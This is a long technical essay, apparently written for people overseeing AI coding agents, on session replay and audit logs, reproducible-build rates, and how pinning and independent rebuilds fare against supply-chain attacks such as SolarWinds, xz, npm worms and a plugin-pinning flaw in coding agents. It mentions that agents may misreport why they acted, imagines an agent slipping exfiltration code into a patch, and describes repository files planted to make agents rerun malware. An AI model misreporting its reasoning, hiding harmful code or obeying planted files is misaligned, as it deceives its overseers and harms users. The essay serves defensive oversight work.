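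Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including the deletion of a production file. They replayed all six in full 20 times and found no divergences, and the cut-point tests distinguished faulty code from repaired code in every case. This shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence about real agents because each incident has only three steps and a deterministic stand-in replaced the model from the start. The tool also can't yet handle parallel tool calls, and it misses any varying call that the developer forgot to mark. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a stricter replay mode that fails when a component reads the clock directly, and identifies the event responsible.

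Mudasiru's *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* puts the recorder in the network connection, so developers don't have to mark anything. A proxy saves every exchange between the agent and outside services, including the model, then supplies the saved replies during replay so that nothing leaves the machine. Mudasiru (2026) reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time, as expected when replay doesn't have to wait for a model. A network proxy alone doesn't capture the local clock or the order of threads, so a coding agent that runs builds and tests would still need a controlled container.

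### What ordinary logs leave out

A list of commands can be enough to repeat a session without showing why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the company tells the `billing` agent not to alter old invoices. As the session grows long, the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent then alters old invoices. The commands replay perfectly, but the overseer wrongly concludes that the agent disobeyed, because the list doesn't show that the harness had dropped the instruction.

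*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) identifies eight points where a harness moves information, including when it shortens the conversation, writes to long-term memory, restores an earlier state or passes work to another agent. Existing tracing formats record times, components and tool calls, but according to the paper they leave out how far the harness should trust each piece of text, which constraints a summary lost, where a stored memory came from, and how many times the agent has used a single approval. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a short record at each point and linking the records by hashes so that later changes are detectable.

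Shah and Kathrotia tested the idea on 240 simulated sessions, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. A standard tracing format revealed 23.3% and raised false alarms in 35% of the fault-free sessions. The full set of records revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. Since Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, the last figure probably overstates how well their system works. The low scores of the simpler logs are easy to believe, because those logs never recorded the missing information.

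Published collections of agent sessions lack even more basic information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found no timestamps in the collections it examined, so they cannot be used to check a rule such as "act within ten minutes of approval". The rules of τ-bench require the user's confirmation before the agent changes anything, but 1,980 sessions from it had no separate record of approvals. Explicit permission appeared in the conversation before the change in 52.5% of them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare log may show that an agent sent data, but not whether the data was protected or a person could have stepped in.

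### The cost of recording

Recording an agent's calls takes little time or storage. Chronicle adds 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call on its small examples. At that rate, the 30 model calls and 30 commands in the `billing` session would total about 86 kilobytes, although real prompts and test output would take more space. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes each, but they mostly contain hashes and labels, so the full text still has to be stored elsewhere. Recordings can also contain passwords and personal data, which Chronicle is designed to remove before saving anything.

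Controlling everything inside the programs adds much more overhead. In O'Callahan and colleagues' tests, recording with rr made four of five workloads take 1.49 to 1.79 times as long. The fifth, a software build that normally took 21 seconds, took 7.85 times as long to record and 11.93 times as long (about four minutes) to replay. rr handles this kind of build poorly because it normally uses several processor cores and starts many short-lived processes, in this case most of the 2,430 it started. The recordings are also large, according to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019). DetTrace slowed software builds by an average factor of 3.49, but slowed a bioinformatics program that made few system calls by less than 2%.

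Coding agents build software often, so they would regularly run into the high-overhead case. A sensible compromise might be to log the calls and commands in every session, and to use rr or DetTrace only when a replay fails for no obvious reason.

### Why did the model do that?

Replaying the `billing` session would reproduce the agent writing 28 for the length of every February. It would not show whether the model forgot about leap years, copied the table from its training data, or had some other reason. The log may contain the model's explanation, but Shah and Kathrotia assume in designing their records that a model may misreport why it acted.

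Overseers can learn more by combining the two kinds of replay. Shen, Tang and colleagues repeated the recorded commands up to a chosen step, then let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it succeeded. In one session, the agent failed a task on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, even though it solved the same task in six of eight ordinary attempts. In the restarts, its success rate fell most sharply at step 19 of 47 and stayed low afterward. The study's four main AI judges read the transcript of that session, and all four said it contained no mistake.

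Across 47 failed sessions, only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chances of success fell most. For about two-thirds of the steps the judges blamed, the restarts showed no fall. Reading a log is evidently a poor way to find where a session went wrong. But the restart method needs an average of 331 restarts per session, and it locates the step without explaining why the model took it.

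Even the complete prompt may not contain everything that influenced the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the harness deleted it from the conversation, but the server kept some of the model's earlier calculations in memory. In 25 of 63 cases, those calculations changed a later decision.

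## How much real software can be rebuilt identically?

The last step in checking the `billing` fix is to rebuild the finished program on an independent machine and compare digests. This works well only if honest builds of the same source usually match. About 97% of the tens of thousands of packages in Debian, a free operating system, rebuild identically. In a sample of Dockerfiles from GitHub, fewer than 3% produced matching builds, even though both builds ran back to back on the same platform.

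Percentages like these are easy to misread because they have different denominators. If researchers try to build 100 projects, 60 builds finish, and 30 of those match, the match rate is 30% of attempts but 50% of finished builds. The rate also depends on what they compared. Two fresh builds made minutes apart should match more often than a fresh build and a file published years ago.

### Debian

New versions of Debian's packages normally enter a branch called unstable, then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. In May 2026, Paul Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of testing if a rebuild doesn't match it, and holds back an update if the package used to match and no longer does. According to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), unreproducible packages already in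 testing can stay for now, and the release team can make exceptions.

A service called reproduce.debian.net does the rebuilds. When Debian first builds a package, it saves a `.buildinfo` file that lists the exact versions of the software installed at the time. The service recreates that environment, repeats the build, and compares the result with the package that users download. Levsen reported that in forky, the next release, 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs were reproducible, as were 98.3% of packages that run on any processor. The PC failures came from 512 source packages. The rate for the current release, trixie, was 95.6%. Users can also check their own machines, and in Levsen's example 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

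An older Debian service runs a harsher test by varying the conditions between builds. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 of forky's source packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible for PCs in this test. Another 3.3% built but did not match, and 0.9% failed to build, so the rate among packages that built was 96.7%. The test is good for finding faults before they cause trouble, but Gevers (2026) argues in a follow-up message that the newer service tests what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they run.

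### Nix

Two figures for Nix, 99.99% and "69% to 91%", are easy to confuse. The 99.99% refers to build environments, and Malka and colleagues measured it without building any packages. They took 200 snapshots of the Nix collection from 2017 to 2023, containing 7,010,516 packages in total, and had Nix work out each package's inputs. They then compared the resulting directory names, which contain a hash of those inputs, with the names recorded at the time. Almost all matched, and the exceptions came from recipes that depend on details such as the version of Nix in use.

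So someone with an old Nix recipe can almost always specify the original environment exactly, but rebuilding it may not produce identical output. To measure how often it does, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* rebuilt 17 of the snapshots, running 709,816 builds over 14,296 hours. More than 99% of the builds in every snapshot finished. In all but one snapshot, between 69% and 91% of packages matched the files that Nix's servers had produced years before.

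The exception was June 2020, when the share of matching Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points to 6% after an update to pip changed how it compiled Python files. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98%. The share of matching Haskell packages stayed at around 60% throughout.

The rebuilds took their source code and dependencies from Nix's own cache, so a library that had vanished from its author's website caused no failure. The results therefore show what is possible for an organisation that stores all its inputs, not whether someone could rebuild the whole collection from the original websites.

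### Ordinary Dockerfiles

Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories from a set of 19,262 that had at least five stars and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Only 1,123 (56%) had a Dockerfile that would build. Solarin built one Dockerfile from each of these repositories twice with the same tools, and the two images were identical in 30 cases (2.7% of the Dockerfiles that built, or 1.5% of the sample). Another 209 matched after Solarin configured Docker to replace the changing timestamps with the date of the code's latest revision. The remaining 884 still differed.

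Those were easy conditions, because package registries had little time to change between the two builds. Malka and colleagues tested a longer gap with 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built. The original image was available for 1,116 of these, and none of the rebuilt images had the same digest as the original. When the researchers compared only file contents, ignoring dates and other metadata, four images matched completely.

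The differences went well beyond harmless details. Of the 1,096 pairs of images whose packages Malka and colleagues could list, only 70 had the same packages at the same versions. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. An overseer who rebuilt such an image two years later to test an agent's patch would probably test it with different libraries.

### Packages from registries

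The 200 packages that `billing` uses come from PyPI, the main registry for Python. Their developers build and upload them separately, using various tools. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) selected 12,180 releases of popular packages. They excluded those containing code compiled for particular machines, which are harder to reproduce, leaving 10,449. They then used Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild to try to find the source of each release and rebuild it. macaron rebuilt 7,106 releases, of which 1,092 (15.4%) were identical to the published file. oss-rebuild rebuilt 5,908, of which 1,131 (19.1%) were identical.

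The tools often could not work out what to build. Of macaron's failures, 42% happened because it could not identify the source repository. A rebuild can also finish but use the wrong source. When rebuilding version 1.5.2 of the library `freezegun`, macaron chose a revision from just before the developers updated the version number, so it produced version 1.5.1.

*AROMA+* (2026) reports similar difficulties with Java packages from the Maven ecosystem. It tried to build 100 packages for which a community project had already published build instructions. Of the 96 that built, 10 matched completely and 37 matched except for an archive of source code.

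F-Droid, an app store for free Android software, has a much higher rate, partly because of how the researchers chose the sample. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) started with 80,139 app versions and selected 18,904 that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They managed to rebuild 15,831 of these (83.7%) in environments close to the original ones, and 94% of the rebuilt apps were still identical to the original apps. The 94% therefore measures how well reproducibility lasts, and the share of all F-Droid apps that are reproducible is lower. At IzzyOnDroid, another Android app repository, 66.7% of all apps were reproducible in June 2026 (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

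The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Collection | Attempts | Builds finished | Identical, of finished builds | Identical, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nix | 17 snapshots, 709,816 builds | Over 99% | 69% to 91%, excluding June 2020 | 69% to 91%, excluding June 2020 |
| Dockerfiles, built twice | 2,000 | 56% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| PyPI, macaron | 10,449 | 68% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
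| PyPI, oss-rebuild | 10,449 | 57% | 19.1% | 10.8% |
| F-Droid, once reproducible | 18,904 | 84% | 94% | 79% |

### Why honest builds differ

Embedded dates are the best-known cause. The Nix researchers found them by searching the differences for "2024", the year of all their rebuilds but none of the original builds. It appeared in 14.8% of the packages that didn't match. Another 2.2% contained settings from the build machine, such as its number of processor cores; 2.2% contained a build ID that changed each time; and 1.3% contained details of the kernel or operating system. Together, these four causes explained only about a fifth of the mismatches. Zwinger describes others, including archives that store the file owner's user ID and languages that go through the items in a table in random order.

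A container image also includes everything the installation left behind. Solarin examined 954 reports on images that still differed after the timestamp fix. System logs differed in 43% of them, caches or small databases in 37%, and compiled files in 20%.

Over longer periods, the bigger problem is that builds stop working. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed F-Droid rebuilds, and missing source code caused another 10%. Older versions failed more often, but when a rebuild finished, the app's age made little difference to whether the result matched the original.

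A digest shows only that two files differ. To find out where, people use diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project. It unpacks both files and any archives inside them, then compares each part with a tool suited to its format to show differences that a person can read. For one version of Joplin, a note-taking app, diffoscope showed that the two builds contained different code. Nanni and colleagues think the build tool probably chose a different version of a library for handling zip files. But an attack would also produce unexpected code, so someone has to investigate.

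The cleanest remedy is to prevent the variation. Many build tools accept the setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives them a fixed date to use instead of the current one. None of the GitHub builds in Malka and colleagues' Docker study used it. In Solarin's example, two builds of a three-line Dockerfile that installs the Flask library became identical once the Dockerfile specified the starting image by digest, gave Flask an exact version, and set a fixed date.

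Another remedy is normalisation, which removes harmless differences before the comparison. Two packages *a* and *b* count as equivalent if

norm(a) = norm(b)

where norm is a function that discards or standardises details that don't affect what the software does. A Python package, for example, includes a small file that names the tool that built it, such as `setuptools (75.6.0)`. If the rebuild uses another version of `setuptools`, that line changes. Another file in the package lists the digests of all the others, so it changes too, and the package as a whole gets a new digest. The program itself is exactly the same.

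Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, ignores the line if it names a trusted build tool, and calculates the digests of the other files itself. It also ignores comments and formatting in Python code. Using it, they found that 3,588 of macaron's rebuilds and 4,374 of oss-rebuild's were equivalent to the published packages. They report these as 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source they had confirmed. The same counts are about 50% and 74% of all rebuilds, which is the denominator used for the 15.4% and 19.1% figures.

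The weaker standard requires more trust because an overseer who relies on normalisation has to believe that none of its rules could hide a malicious change, whereas anyone can compare two digests. Dietrich and White reviewed their rules by hand but did not prove them correct by machine. The tool records which rules it applied. *They don't care about this* (2026), which studies software for secure hardware, uses the term semantic reproducibility for the still broader idea that two programs behave identically.

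The Nix researchers suggest that relaxing the standard may be unnecessary, because their results show that identical builds are achievable at scale. This is reasonable for a distribution that controls its own build tools, but an outsider checking PyPI packages lacks that control and, without normalisation, would have to reject most legitimate packages.

### What a mismatch means for an overseer

Suppose someone tampers with 1 build in 10,000, for instance by breaking into the build server, and the tampered build never matches an honest rebuild. If 10% of honest builds also fail to match for harmless reasons, 10,000 builds will produce about 1,000 harmless mismatches and one caused by tampering. The chance that any particular mismatch indicates tampering is about 0.1%. If only 0.1% of honest builds fail to match, there will be about ten harmless mismatches, and the chance rises to about 9%.

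In general, if *p* is the share of builds that someone has tampered with and *h* is the share of honest builds that mismatch, then

P(tampering | mismatch) = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

The next table keeps *p* at 1 in 10,000 and tries different values of *h*, including two from the studies above.

| Honest builds that mismatch | Harmless mismatches in 10,000 builds | Chance that a mismatch is tampering |
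|---|---|---|
| 81% (PyPI with oss-rebuild, byte for byte) | About 8,100 | 0.01% |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2.8% (Debian forky on PCs) | About 280 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 50% |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but even if tampering were ten times as common, a mismatch at Debian's rate would still be a false alarm more than 96% of the time. At PyPI's rate, a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who receive too many useless alerts start to ignore all alerts, including the few that matter.

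A match is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. If tampered builds never match, a match rules out tampering during the build, however common harmless mismatches are. It does not rule out malicious code that was already in the source. A high reproducibility rate is valuable mainly because it lets the overseer clear more builds without examining them. At Debian's rate, about 97 of every 100 builds would need no further attention, compared with 19 of every 100 at oss-rebuild's byte-for-byte rate for PyPI.

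An overseer can also learn more from a mismatch by checking the package's history. The same packages tend to fail repeatedly, whereas the calculation assumes that every honest build is equally likely to mismatch. In Nix, apart from the 2020 episode, an average of 0.6% of packages went from matching to not matching between snapshots about four months apart. If the overseer investigates only packages that used to match, the chance that a mismatch is due to tampering rises to about 1.6%. This also supports Debian's decision to block packages that stop matching.

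The overseer can also ask a third party to build the program. If all three results differ, the build probably contains something random. If the two outside builds match each other but not the released program, something about the release system is different. The difference could be harmless, such as a directory name, but the overseer now knows to examine that system.

The company should be able to do far better with `billing` than the PyPI average. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls a package verifiable if outsiders can recover what they need to rebuild it from the published package alone. Many of the PyPI rebuilds failed because outsiders had to guess some of this information. The company knows exactly which revision and tools it used to build `billing` and can tell the second builder.

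The 200 dependencies are harder to rebuild identically. If they resemble the pure Python releases in Dietrich and White's sample, oss-rebuild would reproduce about 22 of them byte for byte, and normalisation would raise that to about 84. For the other 116 or so, the overseer would have no independent evidence of how their authors built them.

### Why distributions succeed where containers fail

Containers often hold much the same software as distributions, and many are based on Debian. The difference is largely that Debian's `.buildinfo` files and Nix's derivations specify the versions that went into each build, while a Dockerfile may not.

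Build records are of little use if the files they list are no longer available. Nix can rebuild 14,452 of 14,461 packages from 2017 largely because it still has their source code and dependencies in its cache. F-Droid also keeps detailed recipes, but many of its apps fetch libraries from other people's servers, and some of those libraries are gone.

Distributions also benefit from shared tools. Nix's standard build process sets a fixed date and checks that the output doesn't contain the build directory's name, so individual packagers don't have to remember to do either. A single change to the Nix collection made 3,052 packages reproducible. Packagers often fix reproducibility problems unintentionally. Of 100 fixes that the Nix researchers examined, 76 were routine updates to newer versions of the software. The pip episode shows that shared tools can spread faults just as widely. However,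 a single repair then fixes them everywhere, whereas the author of a typical Dockerfile has to find and fix each problem alone.

Keeping software reproducible also requires continued checking. The Nix community has long monitored the small set of packages in its basic installation image, and over 95% of those have rebuilt identically since 2019, even when the rate for the whole collection dropped. Monitoring probably helped, although the researchers did not test that directly. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that extends monitoring to more of the collection by gathering signed results from independent builders. The system had received more than 150,000 reports when the paper was written.

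A whole container is harder to reproduce identically than a single package because every file in it has to match. If an image contained 200 packages, each with an independent 99% chance of matching, the whole image would match only about 13% of the time, even before counting logs and caches.

Coding agents mostly work in ordinary containers, so an overseer shouldn't expect to confirm an agent's image by rebuilding it from its Dockerfile. The overseer has to rely on the stored image and whoever built it. Starting from one of the reproducible Debian container images that Levsen lists would reduce the amount of software the overseer has to take on trust.

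For the final check on `billing`, the overseer can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing only the finished package. The two builders' containers will almost certainly have different logs and caches, but these differences shouldn't affect the package if both builders use the same build tool and fixed date.

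## Which supply-chain attacks do pinning and rebuilding catch?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, such as a library or an update. Pinning, isolation and independent rebuilds may or may not help, depending on where the attacker gets in. None of them detects a harmful change in the source code itself, which is where coding agents do most of their work.

### SolarWinds

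SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes malware that intruders placed on SolarWinds' build server. When the server compiled Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original once the build finished. Developers who read their source code before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong.

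According to Krebs on Security (2021), the SolarWinds intruders tested the technique in an October 2019 update and were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the altered program and shipped it as a normal update, which about 18,000 organisations downloaded (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). The attack became public only in December 2020.

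Pinning could not have exposed the Orion attack, because the altered program was the official release and had the official digest. A sandbox on the same server would probably have helped little, since malware that controls a machine can change what is inside a sandbox on it. The natural defence is an independent rebuild on a clean second machine, which would have compiled the original source code and produced a different program. But this would have been useful only if Orion's build were already reproducible, since otherwise the difference would have looked like any harmless mismatch. Customers could not have done the rebuild themselves, because Orion's source code is private.

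SolarWinds has since adopted much of this. It now compiles its products so that the output is deterministic, and it sends every build job to a second environment that has no internet connection and that few employees can access. It also destroys build machines after each task, whereas the 2020 malware could persist on a long-lived server and restart with it. Customers still have to trust SolarWinds because it runs both environments.

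### xz

Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend directly or indirectly on xz, a small compression program. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund investigated a half-second slowdown in ssh, a program for remote logins, and found a backdoor in xz. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent three years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer.

Many projects publish a release archive alongside their public repository. The archive usually contains the source code plus generated files, such as manuals and setup scripts, that make building easier. Tan hid the harmful code among the test files in the xz repository, where it did nothing by itself. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archives, which Tan prepared. Most people who reviewed the code looked at the repository, but many distributions built xz from the archive.

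An ordinary reproducible-build check would have passed despite the backdoor, because two honest builders who start from the same bad archive get the same program. Pinning would not have caught it either. The Nix recipe for xz pinned the archive by its digest, so everyone who used the recipe got exactly the archive that Tan had made.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz twice, once from the archive and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository, and comparing the results. If any extra files in the archive are harmless, they should make no difference to the finished program. Comparing the archive directly with the repository doesn't work well, because honest maintainers routinely add files to their archives.

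Malka compared xz built from the archive with xz built from the repository. The results were identical for a healthy version. They were also identical for the backdoored version, because the backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora and stayed inactive on NixOS, the operating system built with Nix. NixOS had nonetheless shipped the bad version to its users. The results differed only when Malka deliberately switched the backdoor on, which produced a library of 258 kilobytes from the archive and one of 210 kilobytes from the repository.

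The experiment makes it likely that the same check on Debian or Fedora would have raised an alarm if anyone had been running it. The check works only for packages that build reproducibly. xz did so in all 17 Nix snapshots that Malka tested, but in 12 of them one or two other packages from the same basic toolset did not. An attacker who knew about the check could have evaded it by putting the activating instructions in the repository, so that both builds contained the backdoor. That would have been riskier for Tan, because reviewers look at the repository.

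The PostgreSQL database project makes its release archive reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository. Few projects do this, and outsiders often have to work out which revision a release came from. Reproducible Builds reports on VCAligner, a tool that matches the files in a release to the repository's history by their content. The usual method, which relies on version labels, appeared to work for 85% of 2,984 Python packages. For the other 15%, auditors would have had to check more than 10.3 million revisions, which VCAligner reduced to under 65,000.

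The overseer of `billing` can avoid the problem by building the release from the revision that people reviewed. If the agent also prepares a release archive, nobody should build from it.

### The npm worms

In September 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Microsoft describes a variant that infected more than 400 packages in August 2026, in a campaign known as ChainDrop. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the count at over 430. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports four more infected releases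 in September.

Pinning works well against this kind of attack. The worm published new, infected versions of packages, and a project that pins all its packages by version and digest keeps installing the old ones. A project that accepts any newer compatible version would have received the infected one the next time it installed its packages. CISA told organisations to pin npm packages to safe releases from before 16 September 2025. The malware typically ran during installation, before any test could start.

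Isolation also helps, because the worm needs credentials to steal and a connection to send them through, and a sealed container can run without passwords or open network access. But the machine that fetches packages for the container has to be online, so it should download them without running their installation scripts. Any infected package it seals into the image will reach every later agent that uses that image. Microsoft therefore advises companies to rebuild shared base images after an infection, as well as cleaning individual machines.

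Rebuilding would have caught some infected packages and missed others. Microsoft found that many of the malicious ChainDrop versions matched no change in the project's public source code, so a rebuild from that source would have produced a different package. But most legitimate PyPI packages also differ from their rebuilds, and if npm is similar, the mismatch would have been easy to overlook.

The campaign's first releases were made differently. Muncaster reports, citing the security company Aikido, that the attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They added malicious files to the main branch and made a release in the normal way. A rebuild from that branch would have contained the same files. The releases also carried valid signed provenance, because the project's real release system had made them.

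### Pinning only the direct dependencies

Pinning is much less effective if it covers only a project's direct dependencies, the packages that the project names itself. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how npm would have chosen packages for a large sample of projects over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies did not reduce a project's exposure to malicious updates. It could increase that exposure in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample.

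The cause is how npm resolves version conflicts. If a project pins one version of a package and one of its libraries requires a newer one, npm can install both. The extra copy may bring further dependencies that nobody has pinned, so the project probably relies on more packages that can change.

A lockfile avoids this by freezing all direct and indirect dependencies, but an npm library's author can't pass a lockfile on to the projects that use the library. And when developers generate a new lockfile, npm again picks the newest versions that the ranges allow. An agent that regenerates a lockfile while fixing an unrelated bug could therefore replace dozens of packages at once, so an overseer should treat any change to a lockfile as a decision about dependencies.

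Hao He and colleagues think coordinated pinning would protect projects better than leaving each project to decide separately. In their simulations, pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their full set of pins to the projects that use them.

### A compromised download site

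An attacker can also replace the finished file on its way to the customer without changing the source or the build. *When Trust Becomes the Attack Vector* (Jamodkar, 2026) describes how attackers took over the official download system for EmEditor, a text editor, and served some visitors an installer containing malware.

A digest catches the replaced installer if the customer got the digest from another source, such as an earlier download or a colleague. It doesn't protect a new customer who copies the installer and the digest from the compromised site. Only some visitors received the bad installer, so two customers who compared digests might have noticed the mismatch. A rebuild would also have exposed the replacement, but only someone with the source code could have done one.

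### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson described an attack that is much harder to find. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to certain programs, and also adds the same alteration to every new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then remove the alteration from the compiler's source code, and each new version will still inherit it from the last, so reading the source won't reveal it.

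Pinning this compiler would only preserve the backdoor, and two builders who used it would get identical, backdoored programs. Malka notes that the xz check has a similar weakness, because the untrusted copy of xz helps build the tools for the second build and could in theory corrupt them. Malka thinks such an attack is too complex to be likely.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is a way to test for Thompson's attack with a second, unrelated compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* the unrelated compiler. Write C(*x*, *s*) for the program that results when compiler *x* compiles *s*. An honest compiler that was built from its own source should reproduce itself, so that C(*A*, *s*) = *A*. The test then takes two steps:

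B₁ = C(T, s)

B₂ = C(B₁, s)

B₁'s bytes will differ from *A*'s because a different compiler produced it. But if *A* is clean, B₁ and *A* are translations of the same source code, so they should behave the same way. Given the same input *s*, they should produce identical output, so B₂ should equal *A* byte for byte. If *A* contains the backdoor and *T* does not, B₁ and B₂ will both be clean, and B₂ will differ from *A*.

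The test requires deterministic compilation, so it depends on the same work as reproducible builds. *T* need not be perfect, but it must not contain a backdoor that affects this test. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code.

The hard part in practice is finding a suitable *T*. Reproducible Builds (2026) mentions a master's thesis in which Laurent Huberdeau argues for using the shell, the command interpreter on Unix-like systems. Huberdeau's C compiler can start from any standard shell and readable source files. Several independent shells exist, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Another approach is to build the compiler in stages from a tiny starting program. Malka says Guix developers have reduced their starting program to 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check.

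### Harmful source code

The table assumes that the victim pins the whole dependency closure by digest and that the honest build is reproducible.

| Where the attack enters | Case | Pinning | Closed environment | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | keyv, 2026 | Delays the bad version until someone updates | Limits theft and spread | Misses it |
| Release archive | xz, 2024 | Delays the bad version until someone updates | Does not reveal it | Catches it only if one build starts from the repository |
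| Package registry | Most ChainDrop packages, 2026 | Delays the bad version until someone updates | Limits theft and spread | Catches it |
| Build machine | SolarWinds, 2020 | Misses it | Little help on an infected machine | Catches it if the second machine is clean |
| Compiler | Thompson's argument, 1984 | Preserves it | Does not reveal it | Catches it only with an unrelated compiler |
| Download site | EmEditor | Catches it if the digest came from elsewhere | Limits the damage | Catches it |

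Rebuilding doesn't catch a harmful change in a coding agent's patch, because the patch changes the source repository itself. Suppose the `billing` agent added a line that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address. As with the leap-year mistake, every digest would still match. The closed network would block the line during the tests, but the line would work on a customer's machine, so somebody has to notice it in the patch.

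Rebuilding is still useful for overseeing agents because it narrows where reviewers have to look for harm. If the agent has no access to the build machines, the compiler or the download site, and someone else rebuilds the program from the reviewed revision, the agent can affect the product only through its patch.

Source review works only if reviewers can read everything in the source. The harmful code in xz was in test files that looked like compressed data, which few reviewers would open. An overseer could require a separate explanation for any binary file and for any change to the build scripts, since the scripts determine what else goes into the program.

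Repository files can also influence agents. Microsoft reports that the ChainDrop worm could add settings files for Claude and the editor Visual Studio Code to repositories, so that using either tool on the project later could restart the malware. Removing the infected npm package would not remove these files. Before sealing an image, the overseer should check which commands the project's own files could cause an agent to run.

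### What pinning costs

Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones. When a library's developers fix a security flaw, a project with a floating version range gets the fix at its next installation, but a project that pins the library keeps the flaw until someone changes the pin. Developers often neglect to do this even when the flaw is public, as He and colleagues note. Some of the developers interviewed by Gamage and colleagues had similar concerns about lockfiles, and one preferred frequent updates to repeatable builds.

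A pinned version can also disappear. One developer told Gamage and colleagues about a library version that appears on PyPI at 9:00, enters a lockfile at 9:30 and is gone by 10:00. Everyone who later installs from that lockfile gets an error, which can be useful because registries also remove malicious releases. A sealed image that already contained the package would keep working without warning, so the overseer needs to compare stored images with lists of withdrawn and vulnerable versions.

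A common compromise is to update regularly but wait a few days before accepting a new release. GitHub added this option to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, in July 2025 and calls the delay a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with an identifiable motive. Most adopters set a single delay for all updates, usually seven days, and few used the options to vary it between major and minor updates.

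Delaying the adoption of new releases protects a project only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. A seven-day delay would have been enough for ChainDrop, because security companies had published analyses within about a day, but far too short for SolarWinds, whose customers received the backdoor for months before anyone announced it. Automated scanners can find some problems, but a delay would achieve little if every project waited and nobody examined new releases.

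The delay also keeps a sealed image out of date for longer. If the company waits seven days before accepting a release and builds a new `billing` image once a week, a security fix could take up to 14 days to reach the agent's environment. The same delay may apply to the product customers use, where it matters more. It therefore makes sense to have a faster route for security fixes, in which someone confirms that the release fixes a known flaw, reads the change and seals a new image the same day.

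### Plugin4Shell

A pin only protects users if the software checks it. Coding agents can load plugins, which add commands or instructions and usually run with all of the user's permissions. Some marketplaces review a plugin and then pin the reviewed revision so that its developer can't change it afterwards.

*Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure that the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned revision but did not verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore get different code installed while the pin still appeared to hold. The user did not have to click on anything, and marketplaces could not fully fix the problem because the missing check belonged in the agent.

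AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the vendors evidently took the flaw seriously. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, while Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin that someone had installed long before.

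Red Hat (2026) warns that when a plugin is installed without a pinned version or digest, the user gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

An overseer who relied on the entry "installed at the approved revision" in an agent's log would have been wrong to do so, even though nobody had altered the log. It is safer to install plugins while preparing the image, compare a digest of the files that arrived with the digest of the reviewed files, and turn off automatic updates.

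### Package names that don't exist

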